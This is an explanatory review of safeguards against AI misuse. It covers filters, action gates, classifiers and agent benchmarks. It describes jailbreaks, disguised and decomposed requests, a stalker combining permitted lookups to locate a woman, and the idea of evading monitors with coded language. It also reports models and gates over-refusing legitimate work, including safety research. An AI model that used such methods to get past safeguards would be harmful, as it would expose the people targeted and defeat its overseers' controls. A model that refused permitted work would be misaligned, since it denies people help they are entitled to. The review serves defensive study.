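The 2025 preprint concluded that an aligned system's "intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment". The abstract of the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), drops that sentence and concludes that filtering needs both computing resources comparable to the model's own and access to the model's internals.

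The proof supports the demand for comparable resources better than it supports the claim about judgment. A company could have a second model, as large as the first, judge every prompt. Judgment would still be separate from intelligence, and the theorem about weak filters wouldn't apply. But the company would have to make sure that the judge itself behaved well, and the judge could still fail if someone had planted a secret key in the main model, a case that the preprint covers separately.

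The proof gives a reason to put refusals inside the model. The outside filter can't detect anything harmful in a hidden request. Once the model has decoded the request, it has it in plain form and could refuse at that point, although the proof doesn't show that it would.

There is some evidence that models often fail to refuse harmful requests that have been disguised. Fairoze and colleagues, who took the idea from the theorem, disguised such requests so that a model had to do some work to read them. According to Ball and colleagues, this attack succeeded against Google's Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, and showed that the models' built-in refusals had failed. Quanta Magazine describes the same attack as getting past filters. Outsiders can't easily tell which control failed in a commercial product, so the attack is good evidence that the products were vulnerable but weaker evidence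 about trained refusals in particular.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, make a more general argument against relying on training. Many common methods make harmful answers less likely without making them impossible. If the original model gives an answer y to a prompt x with some probability, the trained model P′ still does:

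P(y | x) > 0 implies P′(y | x) > 0

This rules out a perfect guarantee but leaves the size of the risk largely unknown, because the remaining probability could be so small that nobody would ever receive the answer. Dutt and colleagues also tested a range of models with filters, giving the filters progressively more computing power. The rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero. However, they used keywords to identify harmful answers, so some of those that remained may have been harmless text containing suspicious words.

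A detector that reads the model's internal states is a possible compromise between an outside filter and a trained refusal. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) calls outside filters the best option for someone who can't look inside the model, but argues that they miss its richest source of evidence. Neither impossibility argument covers such a detector. Ball and colleagues assume that the filter has no access to the internals, and Glukhov and colleagues set aside methods that use them, though they doubt that anyone could prove such methods reliable. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) avoids the hardness results differently, by combining the probabilities that several models give to an output instead of inspecting the output itself. The method still needs other safety training alongside it.

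None of this helps the profile agent tell the stalker from the process server, because both ask openly and in the same words.

### What a gate on actions can guarantee

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, starts from the same theorem as Glukhov and colleagues but uses it to argue for gates. McCann looks at effects, which are actions in the world such as sending a message or changing a database. Every system that can take such actions has one boundary around what it can do and another around what its controls cover, and anything it can do outside the controls is a risk. In McCann's example, a company filters an agent's emails for sensitive information, but the agent can also send data out through its web browser, which the filter doesn't check.

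Rice's theorem rules out any method that correctly predicts, for every program an agent might run, whether it will ever break a rule. McCann therefore proposes letting the program compute freely but act only by submitting structured requests to a single boundary, which carries out or refuses each one. Ordinary code can always determine whether a request carries the right permission, because it only has to read the request's fields.

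McCann also argues against relying on monitors with small gaps. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways in which a system can act, and each of n actions has an independent 1% chance of falling in the gap, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 100 actions, that is 63%. The independence assumption is doubtful, since an agent that never uses the unmonitored tool stays covered no matter how long it runs. For a determined misuser, though, the figure is probably too optimistic, because once he finds the gap he can use it every time.

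Bhattarai and Vu share McCann's view that training can't provide guarantees, since planted text always has some chance of passing for an instruction. Their theorem about the Command Gate, the rule-only gate described earlier, does provide one for actions. With A for the gate's fixed list of action types and σ for the function that gives its verdicts, the theorem has three conditions:

- σ is deterministic.
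- Every action goes through σ.
- σ contains no language model.

If all three hold, then no sequence of outputs from the model can make the system carry out an action a when

a ∉ A or σ(a, details, context) = deny

The theorem is true almost by definition. If nothing runs without σ's approval, and the model can't change σ, then an action that σ denies doesn't run. The hard part is meeting these conditions. If a developer connects even one new tool directly to the agent, that tool can run without σ's approval, and the theorem no longer applies to the system.

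The theorem also guarantees only that the gate enforces the rules it was given. McCann writes that a gate with a bad policy "faithfully executes the bad policy". Bhattarai and Vu accept the same limit and call gate design "genuinely difficult", because deciding whether an arbitrary action is safe again raises the kind of problem that no procedure can solve in general.

So the advocates of gates don't really contradict the critics of filters. It is still just as hard to tell whether an action will hurt somebody. With a rule-only gate, the person who writes the rules has to decide this in advance, for whole classes of action, without knowing who will use them or why.

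### Three permitted lookups

Suppose the profile agent's operator installs a perfect Command Gate. The gate blocks any search for a private person's home address unless court records confirm a case, and it allows searches for less sensitive facts. The stalker has no case, so he asks about three other things.

| Lookup | What he learns | Who else might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Her employer | The building she works in | A recruiter |
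| Her gym | A place she visits regularly | A friend who wants to join |
| Her commuting hours | When she leaves work | A colleague offering a lift |

The gate allows all three. If she leaves the office at half past five and her gym is around the corner, he knows roughly where she will be at a quarter to six, so he no longer needs her home address. The gate has enforced every rule correctly, and the theorem still holds.

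This is decomposition, and Glukhov and colleagues describe it under the name "mosaic prompts". They write the prohibited whole as w, the permitted pieces as e₁, e₂ and e₃, and the way of putting them together as S:

w = S(e₁, e₂, e₃), where every eᵢ is in P but w is not

A gate that checks each piece separately will find that each one is in P. Making the check more accurate doesn't help, because the gate never receives w. Glukhov and colleagues point out the same loophole in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where several robots, none of which may harm a human, each perform a step that seems innocent and together poison someone.

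Decomposition works only if the attacker knows how the pieces fit together and the pieces contain something he doesn't already know. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a model that will output any single letter. A user could assemble any secret from those letters, but only if he already knew it. Someone who wants to build a complicated weapon may fail because he doesn't know which parts to ask for. The stalker has a much easier task, because the agent supplies facts he lacks and anyone can work out what they mean together.

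The operator could add gyms and commuting hours to the prohibited list, but the stalker could then ask about her running club or her children's school. Prohibiting every fact that might help locate someone would block most of the searches a people-search agent is meant to do.

### Memory across requests

A better rule would depend on what the user has already learned. The operator could include the account's earlier requests in the context that σ receives, and add a rule that no account may collect both a place and a time for the same private person without further evidence. The gate would allow the questions about her employer and gym, then hold the one about her commuting hours. If the stalker asked about her hours first, the gate would hold the question about her employer instead. The rule is still deterministic, so the Command Gate theorem still applies.

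This gate would also hold the same request from a process server planning to serve the woman papers as she left work. The process server could provide a case number and continue, but a friend organising a surprise party would have nothing to provide. A gate with memory can track what a user is accumulating but can't determine why.

Researchers who study decomposition largely agree that a defence needs this kind of memory. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who obtain remote jobs under false identities. They ask a model for cover letters and interview answers, and their requests look like those of ordinary job seekers. *Magnet* (2026) aims to detect misuse from the abilities and materials a user builds up across conversations. For its test data, experts split harmful goals into subtasks and gave each subtask to a fresh assistant,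 so no single conversation contained the whole plan.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, agree that a monitor can stop such an attack if it can group all of the attack's requests, and then examine what happens when it can't. If the stalker opens three accounts and asks one question from each, a gate that keeps a separate history for each account will have only one harmless request in each history.

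Their experiments used 91 tasks and 11,393 legitimate requests for the same capabilities that the attacks needed. They allowed each defence to deny at most 1% of those legitimate requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Each of the ten defences either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. One had an exact record of which operation each request served, which suggests that understanding individual requests better wouldn't have solved the problem. On types of task the defences had not encountered before, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, and all succeeded within two.

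The profile agent's operator may be in a better position than these figures suggest, because every request names its target. The gate could group requests by the person they concern instead of by account. Sun and colleagues prove that, for an attacker with a fixed plan who doesn't retry, the best possible trade-off between security and usefulness depends entirely on how legitimate requests for the same capabilities are grouped. Thousands of programmers might ask for code that sends a file, so the operator learns nothing from one more request. Very few people look up a particular private individual in a given week, so three new accounts asking about the same woman would stand out. This would work less well for someone with a common name or someone in the news. The operator would also have to keep a sensitive record of whom people look up.

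Even this fails if the stalker uses separate services. The stalker can get her employer from the profile agent, her gym from a competitor and her hours from a third company, so that no company holds more than one piece. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) shows the general problem. An attacker sends the difficult but innocent parts of a task to a capable, well-behaved model and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker model that doesn't refuse. The capable model can therefore contribute to the harm even if it behaves perfectly at every step. In the paper's tests, combinations of models produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone.

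Companies could pool their logs, but a shared database of who is searching for whom would be a valuable target for stalkers. It still wouldn't include what a user learned offline, such as by standing outside someone's gym.

Another approach is to limit how much the answers reveal, rather than try to recognise the user's plan. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes a bound on the expected amount of prohibited information a user can extract, and a mechanism that enforces it by sometimes returning a blank reply. The more a reply could reveal in the worst case, the more likely it is to be blank. This guarantees protection against decomposition, but only if the attacker has a limited number of queries, and a stalker with three accounts gets three times the limit. Honest users also receive some blank replies.

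### Raising an attacker's costs

These impossibility results concern whether an attacker can succeed. They don't determine how much time, money or skill an attack takes, which matters more to most operators. Glukhov and colleagues accept that trained detectors can make attacks harder, and recommend adding conventional measures such as access control and user monitoring. McCann accepts that several imperfect layers can be safe enough for many deployments, and demands a guarantee only for systems where a single failure would be severe.

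A simple calculation shows why a control's error rate isn't enough to judge it by. If each attempt costs the attacker c and gets through with probability p, and the attempts are independent, his expected cost is:

c / p

In a hypothetical example, one gate misses only 1% of harmful requests but lets users retry for ten cents, so a successful attack costs $10 on average. A second gate misses 10% but closes the account after each refusal, and a new verified account costs $20. A successful attack on the second gate costs $200 on average, even though its false-negative rate is ten times higher. Attackers who learn from refusals would pay less, especially at the first gate.

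If the stalker decomposes his task, the gate allows every request, so p equals 1 and he pays only for his accounts. Three accounts would cost $60, about twenty times the $3 that Chen and colleagues' agent needed to profile a person. That might deter someone idly curious about a former partner, but probably not someone determined to find her.

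## Experiments on keyword filters, classifiers and trained refusals

Experiments can measure how often a control on text fails and how much work an attacker has to do, which the theorems leave open. Researchers usually either give the control a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts and count its errors, or pay people to break it and record how long they take. The second method is much closer to an attack by a determined misuser, who doesn't stop at the first refusal.

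### Alarming words

Google built C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, and discarded every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene and sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues audited the collection in 2021 and found that this filter had removed a disproportionate share of text by and about minorities, including inoffensive pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people. The filter acted on training data, but a similar filter on requests would wrongly block people whose ordinary vocabulary overlaps with the list.

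Models trained to refuse unsafe requests had the same problem as keyword filters. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) mixes unsafe questions with safe ones that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Some models of the time, especially Meta's Llama 2, refused many of the safe questions because they had learned something like a list of banned words in training.

Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones also over-refuse. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four newer models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to engage with the research. The whole subject seems to have triggered these refusals, so a developer couldn't fix them by deleting a few words from a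 list.

### How a model learns to refuse

A model that has only learned to predict web text has no particular tendency to decline requests. Developers add one in later training. They collect harmful and harmless requests, have people or other models write or rank answers, and adjust the model to make it more likely to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. The model has to infer the rule from these examples. If most examples containing the word "kill" end in a refusal, it may learn to refuse requests because they contain that word.

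OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" trains a model to recall a safety policy and reason about it before answering. Developers first give a model the policy and collect examples in which it works out which parts apply and then answers. They train a model on these examples without showing it the policy, so it has to learn what the policy says. In a second stage, a judge model with access to the policy scores new answers, and further training favours those that score well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) lists this method among the measures that preceded a marked improvement in some companies' safeguards.

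Reasoning should help with questions like the one about the computer process, because the model can consider what the person is asking for, but it still can't tell the stalker from the process server.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of content classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get around a model's safeguards. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a subject. Their subject was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

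The researchers began with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. Under chemical weapons, for example, it prohibits help with acquiring restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, adding known jailbreaks, and having another model invent new attacks. They used the results, along with ordinary harmless text, to train one classifier that checks prompts and another that checks answers.

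The output classifier has a difficult job because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful:

p(harmful | t₁, t₂, …, tₖ)

Here t₁ to tₖ are the tokens written so far. The system cuts the answer off if the estimate exceeds a threshold. One high score is enough, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest. The team therefore trained the classifier on each token's own score at first and gradually shifted to the running maximum. Training on the maximum from the start could be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would then affect what the classifier learns.

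### What the 3,000 hours tested

Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws, to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Their task was to get it to answer ten weapons questions, and they could earn up to $15,000 for a report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. The widely quoted "over 3,000 hours" comes from this estimate.

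None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the team required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and the most successful attacker got answers to six across all of their reports. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that earned points for loosely related material. One report appeared to succeed completely because of a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

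This result is impressive, but nobody could have sold the prototype because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

A later classifier that covered only chemical weapons added fewer refusals and less computation than the prototype, but the paid attackers never tried to break it. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Sharma and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks assembled by software, including 5,681 of kinds absent from its training. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with trained refusals alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. Covering more subjects evidently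 produces more false positives, and these affected people asking about chemistry more than other users.

The 86% success rate against trained refusals counts only attacks that had worked on a model without refusal training, so refusals stopped about one in seven of them. Refusals stopped a similar share, roughly one in eight, of the otherwise effective attacks in a random sample of the attackers' prompts, where about 16% of prompts succeeded against a model without refusal training and 14% against one with it. An input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and both classifiers together cut it to 0.5%. These prompts came from people trying to get past refusals, and the model dates from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about plain requests, which trained refusals often stop, or about models trained to reason over a policy.

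Whether universal jailbreaks are the right thing to count depends on the misuse. Someone making a chemical weapon needs many correct answers in a row. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If every one of ten steps needs a detailed answer, the chance of getting them all is:

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

A safeguard that fails on four questions in ten could be very useful against a weapons project, which needs many answers, but nearly useless against a stalker who needs one address.

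### Judging the question and answer together

Further testing exposed a gap in the two-classifier design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers scattered a harmful request through innocent text, or had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who knew the question. A classifier that receives only the answer can miss the second trick. This is a practical version of the theoretical argument about encoded answers, but the disguise also made the model less accurate. On a difficult science quiz, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of the questions right, but 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another.

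Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then uses it as context to judge the answer as the model writes it. This took 50% more computing than the pair. To save money, they next tried a cascade, in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one. The small classifier can flag traffic more readily because a flag only triggers a check by the larger classifier.

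The final system makes the first stage almost free by using work that the protected model has already done. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

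The probe has to score an answer while it is still being written, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one might begin with the same harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm scores were highest, so it could score the shared opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't stop an answer.

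If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 judges the exchange too. The system then combines their raw scores, before conversion to probabilities:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes. In the experiments that led to this design, the researchers measured success on the same attacks they had used to choose the weights, which slightly inflates the result. Equal weights did almost as well, so this probably doesn't matter much.

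The team ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, in "shadow" mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

Paid attackers tried to break each version. In the table, an attack is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

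| System | Computing cost, older pair = 100 | High-risk attacks found | Attackers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is very large and hard to dispute. The security gain is less certain because attackers found so few high-risk attacks. At the older pair's rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 queries. If finds are independent, they would still have found one or none about one time in nine by chance. The team also changed the questions and the reward scheme during the project, so the attackers' task was not the same throughout.

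The drop in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the older pair of classifiers they tested themselves refused only 0.073%. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks against that pair, after 27 hours of work on average, whereas nobody had found one against the 2025 prototype. The tests differed in their questions and number of attempts, but the obvious explanation is that the prototype was harder to beat because it refused far more traffic, 44%.

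Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade or the final system. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did break the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Is this a filter or a gate?

The exchange classifier is a decision gate because each part of the answer reaches the user only if the score stays below the threshold. Anthropic uses classifiers that can block answers from its commercial models. The Hacker News (2026) describes a set on Claude Fable 5 that detect likely misuse and prevent the main model from responding. One covers cyberattacks and is designed to catch harmful requests made in a single message, so by that description it wouldn't help much against a plan spread over several messages.

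A gate can pass a query to another model instead of refusing it. ITPro reports in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* that Fable 5 hands "high risk" queries to an older model, Opus 4.8. This makes false positives less harmful, since a chemistry student whose question the classifier wrongly flags may still get a decent answer.

The final system is also partly built in. Its probe works only on the activations of the model it protects, so nobody can move it to another model without retraining it. But the second stage is a separate model, and the operator has to run both stages. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model could leave both out.

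The system still evaluates only the text and the model's processing of it, so in this respect it remains an unusually good content filter. Such a filter is adequate for a question about making nerve agents, because almost nobody has a legitimate need for the full answer, but the request for a home address requires a query gate that can check a fact about the person asking.

### Judges in other languages and judges with tools

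Most of these tests used English or attacks that began in English. That is a serious limitation in refugee and asylum settings, where Mozilla.ai, a company that builds open-source AI tools, examined guardrails. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes tests based on 120 pairs of scenarios about refugees and asylum seekers in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. Native speakers scored language models' answers, and the team turned recurring failures, such as unsafe referrals, into written policies for guardrails to enforce in English and Farsi.

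The guardrails gave different scores under the same policy in English and in Farsi. An operator who tests a gate in English therefore can't assume the same error rates for Farsi speakers, who may face more wrongful blocks or less protection. The guardrails also often approved answers they had no means of checking, since the text alone doesn't show whether an aid organisation exists or a law is still in force.

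The team then gave judge models tools such as web search. At a conference in June 2026, 35 participants chose scenarios and compared judges with and without the tools. The verdicts agreed 90% of the time. In one case, searching confirmed an answer's claims and raised its score. In another, it revealed a factual error and lowered the verdict from a pass to borderline. Judges with access to the tools did not always use them, and use varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web on every run and made 4.1 tool calls on average, while GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2.

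This was a demonstration with scenarios that the participants picked, and agreement between two judges doesn't show that either was right. Still, a judge that looks up whether an organisation exists does the same kind of check as a query gate that looks up a court case. In both, making the check compulsory is safer than letting the model decide whether to run it.

### How long experts take to break deployed safeguards

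Nearly all the evidence on Constitutional Classifiers comes from the company that makes them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests safeguards from several leading developers and has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The jailbreaks reliably extracted prohibited answers that were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The Institute measured how long an expert took to get past the safeguards on biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The first model took 10 minutes, because a publicly known attack worked. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop such an attack.

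However, biology is among the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk by one of the Institute's researchers, reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The Institute also found that some systems answered certain prohibited requests without a jailbreak.

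Developers can choose where to put their effort, and the Institute suggests that subjects with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend without blocking honest users. Finding a person's address, however, has a great many legitimate uses. The operator of the profile agent should therefore expect its safeguards to be much closer to the 10-minute case than the seven-hour one, unless it pays for stronger ones.

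A more capable main model doesn't seem to provide that protection by itself. When the Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition, the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The Institute attributes the differences in safeguards mostly to how much effort companies put into building and testing them.

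Hours of expert time are also becoming a less dependable measure of an attacker's effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attack that took one person seven hours to develop can also be used by many others if it becomes public before the company fixes the flaw. With an open-weight model, the company can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

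### A release that waited for better classifiers

Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), disclosed the pause on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and counted it among the "costly delays" that the company had accepted. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that Anthropic thinks stronger models need.

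A classifier that is good enough for one model can be inadequate for its successor, because the same miss rate does more damage if each missed answer is more useful to an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that an attacker and a capable model could communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. Disguises may also become more useful to attackers. The attacks that reduced Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 49% or less would have spoiled many of the answers an attacker wanted, but a stronger model could lose as much accuracy and still give better answers than Opus 4 did without a disguise.

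## Experiments on agents and action gates

The classifiers and refusals tested so far were meant to stop a model from writing harmful text. An agent can also take harmful actions, such as sending a threatening email or placing an order. A model that refuses to explain how to commit a crime might still carry out the steps if a user presents them as a list of routine tasks.

### Do refusals hold when the model has tools?

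For *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 malicious tasks for agents, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. They expanded these to 440 by making some versions vaguer and adding hints to others. In one harassment task, the user gives the agent a fictional man's email and home addresses and tells it to send him threats and publish both addresses online. Each task requires two to eight tools, usually in a particular order.

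The tools are simulated, so the agent can "send" an email and receive a confirmation, but nothing leaves the computer. This makes the benchmark safe and inexpensive to run, but it also makes the tasks easier than real crimes. A high score therefore shows that a model will attempt the tasks and has basic competence at them, but not that it could do serious damage.

Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a checklist for each task, with items such as whether the agent called the right tools and wrote to the right address, and gave partial credit. A language model judged only narrow points, such as whether an email was on topic, whereas in many other tests it decides whether an answer is harmful overall. They scored separately how often the agent refused. Every task also has a harmless version, such as sending the same man supportive messages, to show how well the agent performs when it has no reason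 to refuse.

The table gives results for five models of the time, first with plain requests and then with a jailbreak template, a fixed text the researchers wrapped around each request.

| Model | Refused, plain request | Harm score, plain request | Refused, with jailbreak | Harm score, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 13.6% | 72.7% |
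| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 15.7% | 3.5% | 56.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 68.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.7% | 11.1% | 90.5% | 6.6% |

Mistral Large 2 refused almost nothing, so someone misusing it didn't need the jailbreak template. For the next three models, the template removed most refusals on the first attempt, although the researchers had tuned it mainly on a single task. Claude 3 Haiku refused slightly more often with the template, so the paper's description of it as "universal" is too strong.

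The jailbreak reduced the agents' competence only slightly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the tasks it no longer refused, against 82.0% on the harmless versions of the tasks. By contrast, the disguises that attackers used against Anthropic's classifiers made the model much less accurate. When the researchers ran each jailbroken task five times and kept the best result, GPT-4o's harm score rose from 70.7% to 83.7%.

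To compare agents with chatbots, the team rewrote some of the tasks so that models could answer in text alone. All four models tested refused plain requests more often in chat. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat versions and 50% of the agent versions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%. The paper reports a sample of 76 tasks, but its percentages fit 44. With either sample size, Claude's gap is only three to five tasks, while GPT-4o's is larger and harder to dismiss. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that developers had focused their refusal training on chat.

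Part of the gap may come from the agents' standing instructions, which required them to use every necessary tool and barred them from asking the user any questions, including what a request was for. When the researchers added an instruction to refuse malicious or illegal activity, GPT-4o's refusals rose from 48.9% to 82.6% for plain requests and from 13.6% to 89.4% under the jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 still refused nothing under the jailbreak. The researchers hadn't tuned the jailbreak template against the new instruction, so a determined misuser could probably get past it more often than these figures suggest.

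A jailbroken model sometimes starts a harmful task and then refuses to continue. This late refusal can be more useful in an agent than in a chatbot. A chatbot may have already given the harmful answer, but an agent that stops before the last step may not have taken the harmful action, such as sending an email.

### Newer models on malicious tasks

All of those models are now obsolete, and their successors haven't improved steadily. Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, ran AgentHarm's harmful tasks on two later models with plain requests. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 72% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 52.6%, both lower than their 2024 predecessors in the table. The two teams may have set up their agents differently, so these results are only weak evidence of a decline, though they show no improvement.

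Anthropic now runs its own tests of malicious use. The contents list of its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has separate entries for malicious use of Claude Code, malicious computer use (in which the agent operates a screen and keyboard) and influence campaigns. According to *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, an article about the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 card, Opus 4.6 refused 88.3% of malicious computer-use tasks without added safeguards, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused 77.7%. The tests included surveillance and unauthorised data collection, so they are especially relevant to a people-search agent.

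Claude Mythos Preview refused 96.7% of malicious tasks in Claude Code and completed 92.8% of harmless and dual-use tasks (those that could serve a good or a bad purpose), according to *Claude Code*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's results. Sonnet 4.6, with an extra reminder attached to its file tool, refused 80.9% of the malicious tasks and completed 97.5% of the others. Mythos Preview therefore stopped more misuse but also failed more honest users, as one would expect from other controls, which also make errors in both directions.

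Anthropic reports the same trade-off for Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious cyber requests in Claude Code "much more reliably" than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Newer models are not always safer. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety, according to Anthropic's system card. Anthropic also acknowledged that the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

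The 96.7% refusal rate can't be compared directly with the 2024 results because Anthropic wrote its own tasks. If the tasks were comparable, it would be a large improvement on most of those results. The model still failed to refuse about one malicious task in 30, and a determined user can reword a request and try again. An operator who can't accept that risk has to add a safeguard outside the model.

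### A gate that checks the agent's plan

Watson and colleagues built a gate called the "superego", after Freud's term for the part of the mind that acts as a conscience. It is a second language-model agent that reads the first agent's plan before anything runs. It can let the plan proceed, block it, ask the user for clarification or suggest an alternative.

The user picks sets of rules called "constitutions", such as one for a vegan lifestyle or one for school-age children, and sets how strictly the gate applies each on a scale from 1 to 5. Another set, the Universal Ethical Floor, always applies. The benchmark tests used only this floor, so they don't measure how well the rules users pick work. In an informal trial with 28 constitutions at once, the system used only a few and justified its choices by citing others that did not exist.

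On AgentHarm's harmful tasks, adding the gate raised refusals from 52.6% to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 72% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4. But the gate was initially of little use because it also refused about 75% of the harmless twins with Gemini and 52% with Sonnet 4, up from around 5% and 2% without it.

The team then revised the gate's instructions twice for Sonnet 4. They told it to judge whether an action was right, not whether the agent was capable of it, and to assume that a user with access to an account has permission to use it and that automating an account isn't harmful in itself. After these changes, Sonnet 4 with the gate refused 96.6% of the harmful tasks and 2.27% of the harmless ones, the same false-positive rate as Sonnet 4 alone. The gate reduced the share of harmful tasks that the model failed to refuse from 28% to 3.4%, removing about seven-eighths of the failures.

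This is the best result here for a gate aimed at harmful users, but there are three reasons to discount it.

First, Watson and colleagues read the gate's mistakes on the benchmark, rewrote its instructions and scored it on the same benchmark again. They say they wrote general guidance and no rules for particular prompts, which is believable. But guidance written to fix mistakes on one set of tasks will usually do less well on a new set.

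Second, the new instructions reduced false positives partly by making the gate more permissive. If someone finds a former partner's email account still open on a shared computer, the revised gate would by default treat his access as permission to use it.

Tuning made the gate match the benchmark's labels more closely, but it may not have improved the gate's judgment, because some of the lost refusals may have been correct. During the tuning, the team reviewed 19 refusals of tasks labeled harmless and judged 11 of them correct, including the refusal of a plan to download other people's videos and repost them. If the harmless set is as large as the harmful one, the tuned gate's 2.27% refusal rate means it refused four tasks in that set. It therefore apparently allowed most of the 11 requests that the team thought it should refuse.

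Third, the AgentHarm requests contained no jailbreaks. The team separately tried about 4,000 prompts that people had written to get around chatbots' safeguards, many of them for older models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gate reduced the share that produced a harmful answer from 9.1% to 2.1%, so almost a quarter of the attacks that had worked still did, even though they were familiar.

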